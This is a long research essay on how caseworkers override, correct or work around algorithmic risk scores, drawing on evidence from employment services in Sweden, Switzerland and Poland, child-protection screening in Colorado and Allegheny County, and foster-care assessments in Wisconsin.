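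The data fit this reasonably well. Added together, the published estimates imply that showing a caseworker a prediction that the client would find work quickly raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points if she had also expected the client to find work within 90 days. If she had expected it to take three to six months, the effect was about zero. Without the software's prediction, caseworkers did not favour the clients they thought would find work quickly, which counts against the idea that they simply preferred easy cases.

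But the researchers did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, so the role of blame remains an inference. An earlier evaluation of the same trial, which Körtner and Bonoli summarise, found faster exits where the software was more optimistic than the caseworker. Both findings can be true, since the software might predict 40 days where the caseworker estimates 80, and both are short. But they suggest different explanations. One is that the software corrects a caseworker who has underestimated her client, and the other is that she works harder because she fears blame.

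If blame is the explanation, caseworkers have a reason not to block pessimistic entries. Imagine that Irena's agency predicts 200 days of unemployment with the health tick and 120 without it, and that her caseworker expects 150. If the tick stays, the caseworker will probably look good. If she blocks it, she has to make Irena's unemployment 20% shorter than she expects to escape criticism. Blocking the tick might get Irena more attention, but it would also give her caseworker a harder target. An agency could avoid this by keeping the new prediction out of performance reviews.

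The trial offers limited evidence on letting staff contribute to the profile's inputs. Caseworkers found the questionnaire cumbersome and felt it duplicated their other paperwork. Most refused to fill it in until supervisors made it almost compulsory. A control for blocking entries would take less of their time, because staff would use it only for disputed entries.

The trial also cannot show how useful the caseworkers' answers were. The service collected them for only five months before building the model, and many clients from that period were still unemployed when the five months ended. The developers had to estimate those longer spells from administrative records alone, so the model could not learn how a caseworker's impression of a client's motivation relates to long unemployment, the outcome the service most wanted to predict.

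### A score that left out the current allegation

Grimon and Mills report much better results from child protection. In their Colorado county, teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They had the hotline's account of the allegation and could look up the family's history. For a random half of households, they could also see a score for each child, from 1 to 20, representing the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

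The researchers measured harm using hospital records, which neither the teams nor the software's developers had. They combined six kinds of visit, including injury visits and avoidable emergency visits, into one index. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, from an average of about 0.17 per child to 0.13. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, from 1.5% to about 0.6%.

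These effects are important if they hold up, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The p-value for the main index is 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers preregistered the six kinds of visit but not the method of combining them into an index, and none of the six fell significantly on its own at that threshold. Most other ways of combining them give similar results. The large fall in the worst 1% was not a preregistered outcome.

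Teams that had the score chose better among children with similar scores, but they did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score and 6% when it did not. Children whom the team decided not to investigate also came to less harm later when the team had the score, although this difference is only marginally significant.

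The trial's closest evidence on overrides comes from decisions about the highest scores. When teams without the software did not investigate children who would have scored 20, those children later suffered harm about 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score and still chose not to investigate, the figure was about 0.1. The difference again falls short of conventional significance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that teams had good reasons for departing from high scores.

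Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the software, this approach would have done no better than the teams that used the software. It would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. Access to the score seems to have helped Black children. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared among teams with the score. But the sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

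The researchers think the score helped even teams that didn't follow it, by saving them the work of piecing together a family's history and leaving them more time for the present allegation. Meeting notes provide some support for this, since teams with the score more often mentioned things such as custody and siblings, and whether something was new or had happened before. These changes were small, about 4 percentage points each. The reductions in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases.

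The software used several hundred inputs, mostly about the family's past contact with the agency, but none about the current allegation. Staff had learned this in training, so they could treat the score as a summary of the past and factor in the allegation themselves, with little risk of counting the same fact twice. Keeping a whole class of information out of every score and leaving it to staff is another way to address the problem that blocking is meant to solve, without having staff remove doubtful inputs from individual cases.

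An employment service could do the same with health by dropping the tick from the model and asking caseworkers to consider each client's present condition. Everyone who has recovered would benefit, but the score would become less accurate for people who are still ill, and caseworkers would have to judge health for every client rather than a few. Grimon and Mills did not compare a narrow score with a broad one, so their explanation of why the narrow one worked remains a hypothesis. Groups also made the decisions in their study, whereas a caseworker alone with Irena has nobody to question her reasoning.

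Teams in the trial saw no explanation of why a score was high. A screener who objected to an old record could discount the whole score, but she couldn't tell how much that record had contributed, so she might have discounted too much or too little. Displaying the score with and without the record would make its contribution clear, but the trial provides no evidence on whether this would lead to better decisions.

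### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested letting caseworkers block inputs to an algorithmic profile in a welfare office. Staff surveys have measured which designs caseworkers prefer, and agency records show how often staff override the algorithm's results in daily work, but neither can establish how blocking an input affects clients.

An experiment that gave the override control to half of an agency's caseworkers and compared their clients with everyone else's would need a very large sample. Suppose caseworkers block an input for 5% of clients, and each block raises the client's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points. The average difference across all clients is then only half a percentage point. If about half of clients find work, a common rule of thumb gives a required size for each group of 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.005², or 160,000 people.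 The Swiss programme-selection pilot, which was large, had fewer than 19,000 people in its treatment group.

In a smaller trial, caseworkers and clients could request blocks, a reviewer would reject the baseless requests, and a lottery would decide which of the remaining blocks took effect. The trial would then need to detect the full 10-point difference, and 400 clients in each group would be enough by the same rule. The agency would treat clients who lost the lottery according to their old scores, so their outcomes would also show whether the old or the new score was more accurate.

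Using a lottery to refuse a block is hard to defend when a doctor has confirmed that the client is well. A lottery is easier to defend for doubtful entries, such as Irena's while she waits for her appointment, or when the agency has fewer course places than good claims. The results would then apply only to doubtful cases. The agency would also have to follow clients who lose a place to someone whose entry was blocked, because the results would otherwise leave out the effect on them.

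The laboratory studies suggest that having the control would make caseworkers more willing to use scores. Such a lottery would not test this, but the agency could do so by switching the control on in some offices and not in others, then counting how often caseworkers open a score before they decide. This would need far fewer clients than a trial of employment effects, and the Swiss pilot already kept the necessary log in 2005.

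## What the records of working systems show about overrides

Nobody has run that lottery, but several agencies have recorded what staff did with scores in ordinary work. These records cover overrides of outputs and, in Sweden, corrections to inputs. None of these systems is known to have let staff suppress an input.

| System | What staff could change | What a departure required | What researchers could check |
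|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish employment service, 2022 | The inputs, by updating them and rerunning the model; also the outcome | A committee's approval, a written reason or nothing, depending on the direction | Clients' jobs and earnings afterwards |
| Polish employment offices, 2014 to 2019 | The category the software assigned | The software logged every overruling | How often staff accepted the category |
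| Child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2016 | The decision to investigate, but not the score | A supervisor's approval to close a report with a very high score | Whether staff departed more often from scores that were wrong |

### Correcting an input and running the model again

The Swedish employment service introduced its algorithm in 2020, and Rambjer describes how it worked in 2022. A new client registered online and usually had a remote meeting with a caseworker within two weeks. The caseworker then chose one of three options, with a recommendation from the algorithm: leaving the client to look for work alone, referring her to a private firm for job-search assistance, or providing intensive support, such as vocational training or a language course.

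The model used 26 inputs. Six describe the client: age, gender, country of birth, disability, and the level and field of education. Seven concern the job search, including the occupation the client wants, her experience in it and whether she wants full-time work. Another six come from her history with the service, such as the days she has spent registered or in programmes. The last seven describe where she lives, including the median income in her postcode and the share of residents with non-European citizenship. The earlier Swedish models that Desiere and colleagues described did not use gender.

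A caseworker who learned something new in the meeting could update the inputs and run the model again. But the postcode figures accurately describe the area, so correcting the inputs won't help a client who is nothing like her neighbours. Whether to use postcode, like whether to use age, is a decision about the model as a whole.

According to Rambjer's appendix, the software had already scored 72% of clients at registration, and caseworkers updated that score only if new information came up. The first run by a caseworker changed the recommendation in 5% of cases. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, moved by up to 0.8. Recommendations changed less often than scores, partly because most clients scored far from the cutoff. In the first months of unemployment, clients who scored above 0.2 were recommended to look for work on their own, and the average score was about 0.66.

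Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score. If a correction raised a client's score from 0.05 to 0.19, the screen would look the same, so the caseworker could not tell whether the correction had changed the score a lot or not at all.

### A committee, a written reason or a free choice

The service used the algorithm to control which clients, and how many, went into job-search assistance. Caseworkers therefore needed a committee's approval to put a client there against the recommendation, and they had to record a reason to take a client out. They could choose freely between independent search and intensive support. The table shows what happened under each rule. It is calculated from Rambjer's counts for a slightly larger sample than her main one.

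| Recommendation | Cases | Followed | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 118,818 | 91% | 9% to intensive support; none to job-search assistance |
| Job-search assistance | 7,068 | 32% | 40% to independent search; 28% to intensive support |
| Intensive support | 5,477 | 26% | 74% to independent search; none to job-search assistance |

The special working group that handled requests for exceptions seems to have stopped departures altogether. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic study of how the service explains its decisions, cites interviews in which some caseworkers were reluctant to approach the group because it rarely granted exceptions. Having to write a reason deterred far fewer caseworkers. The service strongly advised them to follow a recommendation of job-search assistance, but they departed from it in about two-thirds of cases.

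Some of these departures may not reflect caseworkers' decisions. No field recorded what the caseworker decided, so Rambjer inferred it, largely from whether the client started a programme within three months. Her rule counts an override when a client due for intensive support found a job before it began or was still on a waiting list. Her coding may also partly explain the exact zeros.

Caseworkers overrode the algorithm in 13.5% of cases overall, counting only the choice between independent search and any kind of support. That average is low because the algorithm recommended independent search for most people and caseworkers usually agreed. When it recommended support, caseworkers overrode it more than half the time and left the client to search alone.

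Caseworkers also seem to have given the recommendation little weight for clients near the cut-off. The recommendation changed at that line, but clients just above it and just below it were about equally likely to end up searching alone. Swedish caseworkers would probably have treated Irena, who missed a cut-off by one point, much like someone who cleared it by one. They could not see the scores, so they weren't deliberately making exceptions for clients who narrowly missed it.

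### Whether the departures helped

Rambjer's evidence on results relies on the booking system, which assigned clients more or less at random, so caseworkers had similar mixes of clients. Staff at the central offices did little for clients beyond deciding where to send them, since private firms provided the assistance and a separate unit monitored job searches. If one caseworker's clients did better than another's, the caseworkers' decisions are the likely reason. The main sample has 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers.

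She tests whether help went to those in need by examining how the clients who did not get it fared. If a caseworker sends the people with the worst prospects to programmes, the rest should find jobs at a high rate. Comparisons between caseworkers must hold the size of this remaining group constant, because a caseworker who leaves only a few people to search alone can pick the most promising ones.

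Caseworkers sent some clients to programmes whom the algorithm would have left to search for work alone, and nobody knows how those clients would have fared without a programme. Rambjer estimates these missing outcomes by comparing caseworkers. Suppose, with invented figures, that some caseworkers left 80% of clients above a certain score to search alone, and 62% of those left alone found work. Other caseworkers left 90% alone, and 60% of those found work. Extending the line through these two points to 100% gives 58%, the estimated rate if everyone above that score had searched alone. The estimate is reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the data.

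On this test, the people caseworkers left to search alone were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than those the algorithm would have chosen. About 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, and 71% did better than a random draw. Rambjer writes that the average caseworker did half a point worse than random, but her table shows half a point better. The text is probably wrong, because the table's figures are consistent with one another.

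The service had also weakened its own algorithm by applying cut-offs that rose with the length of unemployment. These moved places towards people who had long been out of work and away from new clients at high risk. Rambjer estimates that the raw score beat a random draw by 2.8 points, while the recommendations built on it did so by only 1.8. The cut-offs therefore reduced the gain by about one point, not much less than the caseworkers' departures did. Political priorities may justify that, since ministers wanted resources to go to people already in long-term unemployment. But a service that wants better targeting should examine its own rules as closely as its caseworkers' decisions.

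To measure the overall effect on employment, Rambjer compared caseworkers who often departed from the profile with those who rarely did. Going from no departures to the average rate lowered the share of clients in full-time work after six months by about 1.4 percentage points. Earnings were about 3% lower. After twelve months, with fewer than half the clients left in the data, the effect on employment was smaller and could have been zero. The six-month drop could have been temporary, because people look for work less while they are in a programme, but leaving out clients still in one shrank the effect only slightly. Her estimates were too imprecise to show whether the harm came from giving support to the wrong people or from withholding it.

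The caseworkers who outperformed the algorithm on need departed from it slightly less often than the others, in 12.2% of cases compared with 13.9%, and were not detectably more experienced. These findings do not support reserving overrides for senior staff.

The paper is an unreviewed draft from October 2025, and the Swedish research institute IFAU lists the project, by Rambjer and Peter Fredriksson, as current research. A year is a short time in which to judge vocational training. The sample leaves out clients under 25, some of the long-term unemployed, and people who went to a local office because they needed an interpreter or could not register online. A conversation may add the most for these clients. In April 2023, the service brought in a new model and let caseworkers override it in any direction without the committee. The new model classifies 74.9% of outcomes correctly, compared with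 68% for the old one and 57% for random classification. Rambjer's results may therefore not apply to the new system.

### Reasons for turning down job-search assistance

Caseworkers had to record their reasons for overrides, which allows a closer look at those that moved a client from job-search assistance to independent search. Rambjer compared the share of these clients who found full-time work within six months with a benchmark of 55.6%, her estimate for all clients if everyone had searched alone.

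| Recorded reason | Clients | Employment rate against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some extent, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already getting help from a body that employers and unions fund | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Client declined the offer | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

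Caseworkers most often overrode the profile because they had private information that the client was about to start a job, and they were usually right.

The caseworkers' own forecasts were moderately good. The benchmark may be unfair to them, since clients recommended for job-search assistance had generally been unemployed for six months or more and may have had worse prospects than average. Rambjer thinks the bias could also run the other way, because the algorithm sent the people with the lowest scores to intensive support instead. Either way, caseworkers do not seem to have predicted badly enough to explain the disappointing results of overrides overall. Rambjer concludes that many caseworkers had another aim, perhaps helping those who would benefit most, and misjudged who those people were.

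Two of the reasons were eligibility rules rather than forecasts. They excluded company board members and clients who were already getting help elsewhere. A caseworker who applied those rules was right to override the algorithm even if the client stayed unemployed. An evaluation that counted every override followed by unemployment as a mistake would penalise her for following the rules.

The clients who declined help did worst. Caseworkers had to consider clients' wishes but could assign the help anyway, and a client who still refused risked a benefit sanction. Nobody knows whether the help would have worked for people who did not want it. Even so, given this result, reviewers should check blocks that client and caseworker agree on, as well as disputed ones. A client who wants to avoid a programme has a motive to ask for a pessimistic entry to be blocked, and a caseworker who wants to avoid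 an argument may agree.

### Natives and immigrants

The algorithm recommended support for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Caseworkers gave it to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives, so they closed most of the gap by adding natives. Rambjer regards the original gap as a bias against natives and credits caseworkers with making access fairer. But natives were less likely to be in full-time work after six months if they met a caseworker who often departed from the algorithm, while the effect on immigrants was indistinguishable from zero.

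The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect differed between immigrants and natives. At six months, the effect was negative for both groups and a little over half as large for immigrants as for natives, a difference well within the margin of error.

The claim about fairness depends on a debatable measure. Rambjer treats support as fairly shared if each group receives it in inverse proportion to its average chance of finding work. If natives averaged 58% and immigrants 46%, immigrants should receive support at about 1.26 times the rate of natives (58/46). But the algorithm is meant to find people with very poor prospects, and a modest difference in averages can go with a large difference at the bottom. If 6% of natives and 15% of immigrants truly had less than a one-in-five chance of finding work, an algorithm that picked out exactly those people would select immigrants at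 2.5 times the rate of natives, and it would count as biased under her measure. The real ratio was about 2.4 to 1. Some of that may have been bias and some of it accurate targeting, and her measure cannot separate the two.

### The letter to the client

Swedish clients learn the grounds for a decision from a letter. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, the software generates the explanation by filling a template with the outcome and a short list of factors, such as city of residence. The letter doesn't include what was recorded for the client under each factor or which way the factor affected the decision. Caseworkers have instructions not to edit the text. Clients who are refused a place in job-search assistance get the letter only if they ask.

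Length of unemployment always comes first on the list of factors. The software ranks the rest with LIME, a technique that builds a simple model to approximate the complicated one for similar clients, then identifies the important factors from the simple model. LIME can produce different rankings for the same prediction.

A factor listed in the letter may even have counted against the decision. In the study's hypothetical example, a client aged 50 has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding work. The service considers her too close to the job market to need help. Her age lowered the estimate and so made help more likely, but the letter would list age among the reasons for refusing it. The letter also omits the cut-offs, which the service adjusts to control how many people enrol. A client could be refused because a cut-off had changed and never find out.

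A caseworker using such a list could easily block an entry that had little effect, or one that was helping the client. Blocking an entry could also make the letter wrong. If the template drew on the original profile, Irena would read that her health had contributed to the decision, even though her caseworker had blocked that entry.

The study recommends a screen where clients can change an input and see how the result changes, which it describes as technically trivial. The same screen could show the effect of a block before anyone committed to it. The study also drafts a letter in which the caseworker says she agrees with the software's assessment, for use only when she does. Decisions that follow an override or a block would need their own wording, and the caseworker would have to write at least part of it.

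### What a low override rate can mean

In 99.4% of cases, Polish staff accepted the category the software assigned, according to a 2015 report that Delobelle and colleagues cite, so the figure describes the system's early days and not the whole period to 2019. Delobelle and colleagues also cite later research in which counsellors accepted a profile they knew was wrong.

An override rate mixes two things, how often the algorithm is wrong and how well staff notice. If the algorithm is wrong for a share e of clients, and staff override a share d of the wrong results and a share f of the right ones, the override rate is

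ed + (1 − e)f

An override rate of 0.6% can result from perfect oversight or from oversight that misses almost every mistake. If the software is wrong for 0.6% of clients, staff would produce that rate by catching every mistake and leaving every correct result alone. If the software is wrong for 30% of clients, they would produce the same rate by catching only one mistake in fifty. They would also produce it by overriding 0.6% of results at random.

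The override rate limits how many errors staff can have corrected. If they overrode six of every thousand Polish profiles, they corrected at most six, so even if only 50 in a thousand were wrong, at least 44 went uncorrected. An acceptance rate of 99.4% is therefore hard to reconcile with effective oversight, unless the profiles were nearly always right or staff had dealt with problems earlier through the way they handled the questionnaire that produced the profile.

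The figure also doesn't show why counsellors accepted the software's results. They may have agreed with them, lacked the time to challenge them, or feared having an override on record.

High override rates are also hard to interpret. Swedish caseworkers departed from three-quarters of the recommendations for intensive support, but the software may have been wrong, the places may have been full, or the clients may have found jobs first.

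An agency can learn more by checking a sample of accepted results as well as a sample of overrides. If ten of a hundred accepted profiles are wrong, staff are missing mistakes, even if their few overrides look sensible. For blocks, the agency can check some profiles in which nobody blocked anything and count the outdated entries. These checks take more work than reading a log, since someone has to contact clients and look at documents, but the log doesn't record the mistakes staff missed.

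### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers check whether staff depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, examines decisions by workers on the county's child protection hotline, who use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help decide which reports to investigate.

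The tool predicts whether each child in a report will be removed from home and whether someone will report the child again. It converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the highest. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros instead of counts from a family's records. Staff saw scores calculated without parts of the family's history, with no warning on the screen. In effect, the fault accidentally suppressed inputs, though most scores were still close to what they should have been.

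The researchers recalculated the scores for 10,946 reports up to December 2017 and compared them with the displayed scores. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate. They also had 12,680 reports from before the tool existed. Workers took notice of the tool. They investigated 77% of the reports that should have triggered the supervisor rule, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%.

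But workers did not always follow the displayed score. When it was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for a report with the same true score correctly displayed. Investigated families whose displayed scores had been too low were also more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened, so the investigations seem to have been warranted. When the software failed to flag a report for the supervisor rule, workers investigated about as often as when the flag appeared.

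The fault did not affect families at random, which limits what can be concluded from these results. The families with wrong zeros had existing records that the fault could erase from the score, and they may have been at higher risk in ways that even the corrected score missed. Workers may have responded to something alarming in the call without ever noticing that a number was wrong.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that access to the raw records helped. Workers could still look up the correct history in the county's data system, and many had learned the job before the score existed. Newer staff, trained with the score from the start, might not do as well.

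The supervisor rule may have led to more unnecessary investigations. In 41 cases the software displayed the flag by mistake. Workers seem to have investigated these cases more often than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations seem to have led to services less often. This is too few cases to be sure, but it is what one would expect if workers found it easier to go along with a high score than to ask a supervisor. Supervisors did agree to close some flagged reports, but the study does not give the number.

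Like the Swedish committee, the rule restricted overrides in only one direction. The county made it harder to leave a high-scoring child uninvestigated, and the Swedish service made it harder to put a client into a programme it wanted to ration. Each agency guarded against the mistake it feared more. An employment service that required a second signature to block a pessimistic entry, but not to leave an outdated one in place, would be making a similar choice, perhaps unintentionally.

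The racial gap in investigation rates was nine percentage points both before and after the tool was introduced. Workers investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports before the tool, and 62% and 53% afterwards. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the county had instead automatically investigated the same number of reports, choosing those with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. Cheng and colleagues (2022), whose research the GroupLens post summarises, also found a wider gap for the algorithm alone (20 points) than for workers using it (nine points).

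Workers with the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced by itself, but no smaller than the gap they had produced without it. They were no more inclined to override the score for families of one race than another. Their gap was smaller than the tool's because they also weighed other things, such as what the caller had said. Neither study shows that the smaller gap was the right one, because that depends on which children were in danger. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, however, the score seems to have narrowed a racial gap in the staff's own decisions.

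An employment service could repeat the Allegheny test without waiting for a fault, because each correction to an input shows that the old score was wrong. If the service keeps the old values and scores, it can check whether caseworkers departed from the wrong scores more often than from others. If they did not, they were probably not noticing outdated entries, and they would rarely use a control for blocking them.

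### Who sees the original score

The hotline workers in Allegheny could make up for the missing history because they could still read it. Caseworkers need the same access to restore a blocked input, since they can't restore an entry they don't know about. But the access that protected children in Allegheny could hurt Irena. A caseworker who reads about her old back injury, beside a note that a colleague has blocked it, may still rate her lower, because the block only controls what the software counts.

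The problem grows when a score is passed to people who don't know why someone changed it. Catalonia's prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk from 43 inputs, 23 of which can change over time (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). Prison staff use the result in evaluations that feed into court decisions on parole. In one reported but unconfirmed case, staff lowered a prisoner's score and gave their reasons, and prosecutors then cited the original score.

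Whether or not that happened, an ordinary override does not prevent it. The original score stays on file and looks more objective than a social worker's explanation, though it may not be. Singh and Castillo point out that several equally accurate models can classify the same person differently, although they found less of this disagreement than is theoretically possible. The inputs may also be out of date, because the prisons are supposed to reassess everyone every six months but often take longer.

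The file should ensure that anyone who can open the original score also sees the current one and the reason for the change. Hiding the original would be a poor remedy, because a prosecutor has a legitimate interest in knowing that staff changed an assessment, and so does a manager reviewing Irena's place on the course. Outsiders with no part in reviewing the decision, such as a training provider, need only the current result and don't need to know that the blocked entry was about health.

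The private firms that assist Swedish jobseekers earn more for clients with poorer predicted prospects, to discourage them from concentrating on easy cases. If a caseworker blocked a pessimistic entry, the client could move into a lower-paying band. The firm would then earn less for helping the same person and have a reason to want the entry restored. The service would have to decide in advance which score determines the fee. Leaving the fee unchanged while the facts are in doubt would at least remove the firm's financial reason to get involved.

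The Swedish timetable also complicates restoring blocked entries. Clients who search alone have a follow-up every six months, usually with a caseworker they have never met, and the software recalculates the recommendation each time. A block that ended after three months would lapse halfway between meetings, and the entry would come back into use without a caseworker reviewing it. Where meetings are this far apart, the block should last until the next one, when the software should prompt the caseworker to renew the block, correct the entry or restore it. That caseworker will not know Irena and will depend on the first caseworker's notes.

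## How staff change inputs when no override is offered

The Swedish and Polish records cover what caseworkers did after the software produced a result. Caseworkers can also influence the result beforehand, because they usually enter the answers it is based on. A caseworker who knows roughly how the scoring works can choose answers that produce the outcome she wants, and this will not be logged as an override. Researchers have found staff doing this in American foster care, and counsellors working around the software in Polish job centres. In Toronto's homeless shelters, researchers found that how staff interview people affects what gets recorded.

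### A needs assessment that also sets pay

Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, studied an agency that serves about 900 families and 1,300 children under contract to an American state. Between August 2019 and March 2020, one of the researchers observed 55 meetings about individual children and interviewed 20 staff. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, identify the state as Wisconsin and draw on two years of fieldwork and 80 meetings. Their 20 interviewees have the same jobs and years of experience as those in the first study and appear to be the same people, so the later study adds detail but does not independently confirm the earlier one.

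The state requires the agency to use an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), in which a caseworker rates a child on 104 items. The assessment's designers meant it to help the adults around a child discuss the child's needs and plan services. The state also uses the ratings to recommend a level of foster home, from 1 to 5, and to calculate the foster carer's pay. Carers are paid more for children with greater needs, which is reasonable in itself because a child in distress takes more of a carer's time.

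A carer's pay falls when a child settles down, because the assessment is repeated every six months and rates the child's behaviour over the past 30 days. For example, if a carer who receives $1,500 a month spends six months taking a boy to therapy and it works, her pay might drop to $1,000 after the next assessment. One supervisor said such carers are "punished because the kid's needs go down, and so does the rate".

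Caseworkers have no discretion over the payment the software calculates for a foster carer. If the carer objects to the amount, caseworkers raise the child's ratings until the software gives an acceptable figure. Saxena and Guha report several motives. Good foster homes are scarce, and a child who loses one may have to move again, which tends to be harmful. Staff also think the basic rate is too low. Some carers, who run foster care as a business, expect to be paid as much as they were for the previous child, whatever the new child needs.

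Some of these motives deserve more sympathy than others, even when they lead staff to enter the same false answer. A caseworker who inflates a rating to keep a child in a good home is probably helping the child, but one who does it to meet a carer's usual price is spending public money to avoid a quarrel.

Some changes add information to the profile that only staff have. Staff knew of a child who became seriously ill around the holidays every year, when one of the foster carers had to leave work to provide full-time care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days and has no way to record a crisis that staff expect, so they raised the scores in advance. The record then described an illness that had not yet begun, although the staff's prediction may have been very good.

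Staff also change ratings when the recommended type of place isn't available. CANS might recommend a residential centre for a child with severe needs, but most centres have few openings. Staff then alter the scores so that the child can go to a group home or foster home that is poorly equipped to meet those needs. The false ratings hide the shortage of places as well as the child's needs, so anyone who uses them to plan next year's places will underestimate how many the state lacks.

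Fourteen of the 20 interviewees (70%) said that CANS left out information they considered important, such as a child's trauma and social support. Caseworkers cannot add this information by blocking parts of a profile. Some of the study's other percentages do not match the counts beside them.

The sample was also better suited to describing the practice than to measuring how common it is. Eight interviewees were supervisors and only two were case managers, who deal directly with families. The researchers chose experienced staff because most case managers leave within two years. Supervisors have little reason to invent a practice that reflects badly on their own teams, so it almost certainly happens. But neither study independently reassessed the children, and staff did not settle carers' pay in the meetings, so nobody knows what share of ratings were false.

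### When staff leave the answers alone

The same staff seem to have treated another unpopular tool differently. Wisconsin requires a checklist for the risk of sex trafficking, and a case goes to a specialist team if it shows one serious warning sign or three lesser ones. Fifteen interviewees thought the checklist missed important context. One case manager complained that it led colleagues to ask whether a teenager's long-term boyfriend was her pimp. Yet a supervisor on the specialist team said the team was getting a large number of unnecessary referrals. Many workers must therefore have ticked the boxes despite their doubts.

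Perhaps workers' fear of missing a real case outweighed their irritation. A carer's income also does not depend on the answer. Some workers may still have left boxes unticked, but staff who dislike a tool evidently do not always falsify its inputs.

The agency's managers had developed their own assessment, in which a team discusses a child under seven headings and scores each one. They refused to combine the scores into a single index because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate one. Most interviewees liked this tool, though 11 said it added to their workload. The agency also gave staff training and time to use it, so its popularity doesn't prove the managers were right about the index. If pay distorts the CANS ratings, the state could fix a carer's pay for the length of a placement, which would give caseworkers less reason to hide a child's progress.

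### Choosing the answer in Polish job centres

Polish counsellors could officially overrule the software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which makes their case a harder test for any new control. According to a project description from NCN, Poland's National Science Centre, two of the three profiles could exclude people from some programmes unless the counsellor intervened. Yet counsellors accepted 99.4% of the software's choices, as Scott and colleagues also note.

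Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why counsellors who criticised the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it. They found that the reluctance depended on policy and on how offices were run. The factors they examined include ambiguous rules, electronic surveillance, managers and working conditions. They also found that counsellors worked around the software in ways that left no visible correction. A counsellor who disagreed with the software's result and acted on that disagreement could therefore still appear in the statistics as having accepted it.

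In *How Context Matters* (2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on software and neglected the circumstances in which they work. Training in resisting automation bias would do little for a counsellor who already distrusts the result but does not want her name on an override.

Counsellors had a lot of discretion in filling in the questionnaire. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, the software used eight pieces of information from registration and 15 from an interview, and one interview question had 22 preset answers. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how counsellors asked open questions and fitted clients' replies into the preset answers. Counsellors were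 advised to keep the questionnaire out of clients' sight, so a client could not easily check which answer the counsellor had picked.

If Irena told a Polish counsellor that she had once hurt her back and that the warehouse had now closed, the counsellor might have to choose between an answer about health and one about the local job market. Both could be fair summaries, but they might lead to different profiles. Picking the more helpful answer would not be lying, unlike a Wisconsin caseworker's reporting symptoms a child does not have. The choice would also be almost impossible to detect, because the file records the answer but not the conversation.

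*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that the government had presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country. It did standardise how answers were converted into a profile, but how a conversation was turned into answers still depended on the counsellor. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied their statistical model. Counsellors who doubted the profiles therefore had good reason to, though their own handling of the questionnaire may have been one cause of the unreliable data.

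AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives another reason not to assume that counsellors agreed with the 99.4% of profiles they accepted. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These figures do not show how many profiles counsellors thought were wrong, because an office can dislike a tool and still find most of its results tolerable. No one knows how many profiles counsellors steered by changing the inputs, either. If they steered 50 in every 1,000 (an invented figure) and openly overruled six others, the log would contain only about one in nine of their interventions.

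### What people tell the worker at the desk

An entry can also be misleading when the worker follows the rules exactly. For *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 staff at eight service providers in Toronto and observed 21 at work for about 60 hours. The staff recorded answers in a city database, used them to find a suitable bed or service, and in shelters rated each person's needs as low, medium or high. Neither the answers nor the ratings fed a predictive score.

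One man arrived at a shelter straight from hospital. Workers noticed that he was weak and had trouble on the stairs, but he said he had no medical problems, and they recorded his answer. They wanted to respect his choice and let him rest, and expected a housing worker to ask again once he trusted them. Another client, angry after a long search for help, looked white to the worker who asked his race, but said he was black. Staff have instructions to record such answers as given, although race can affect a person's priority for housing.

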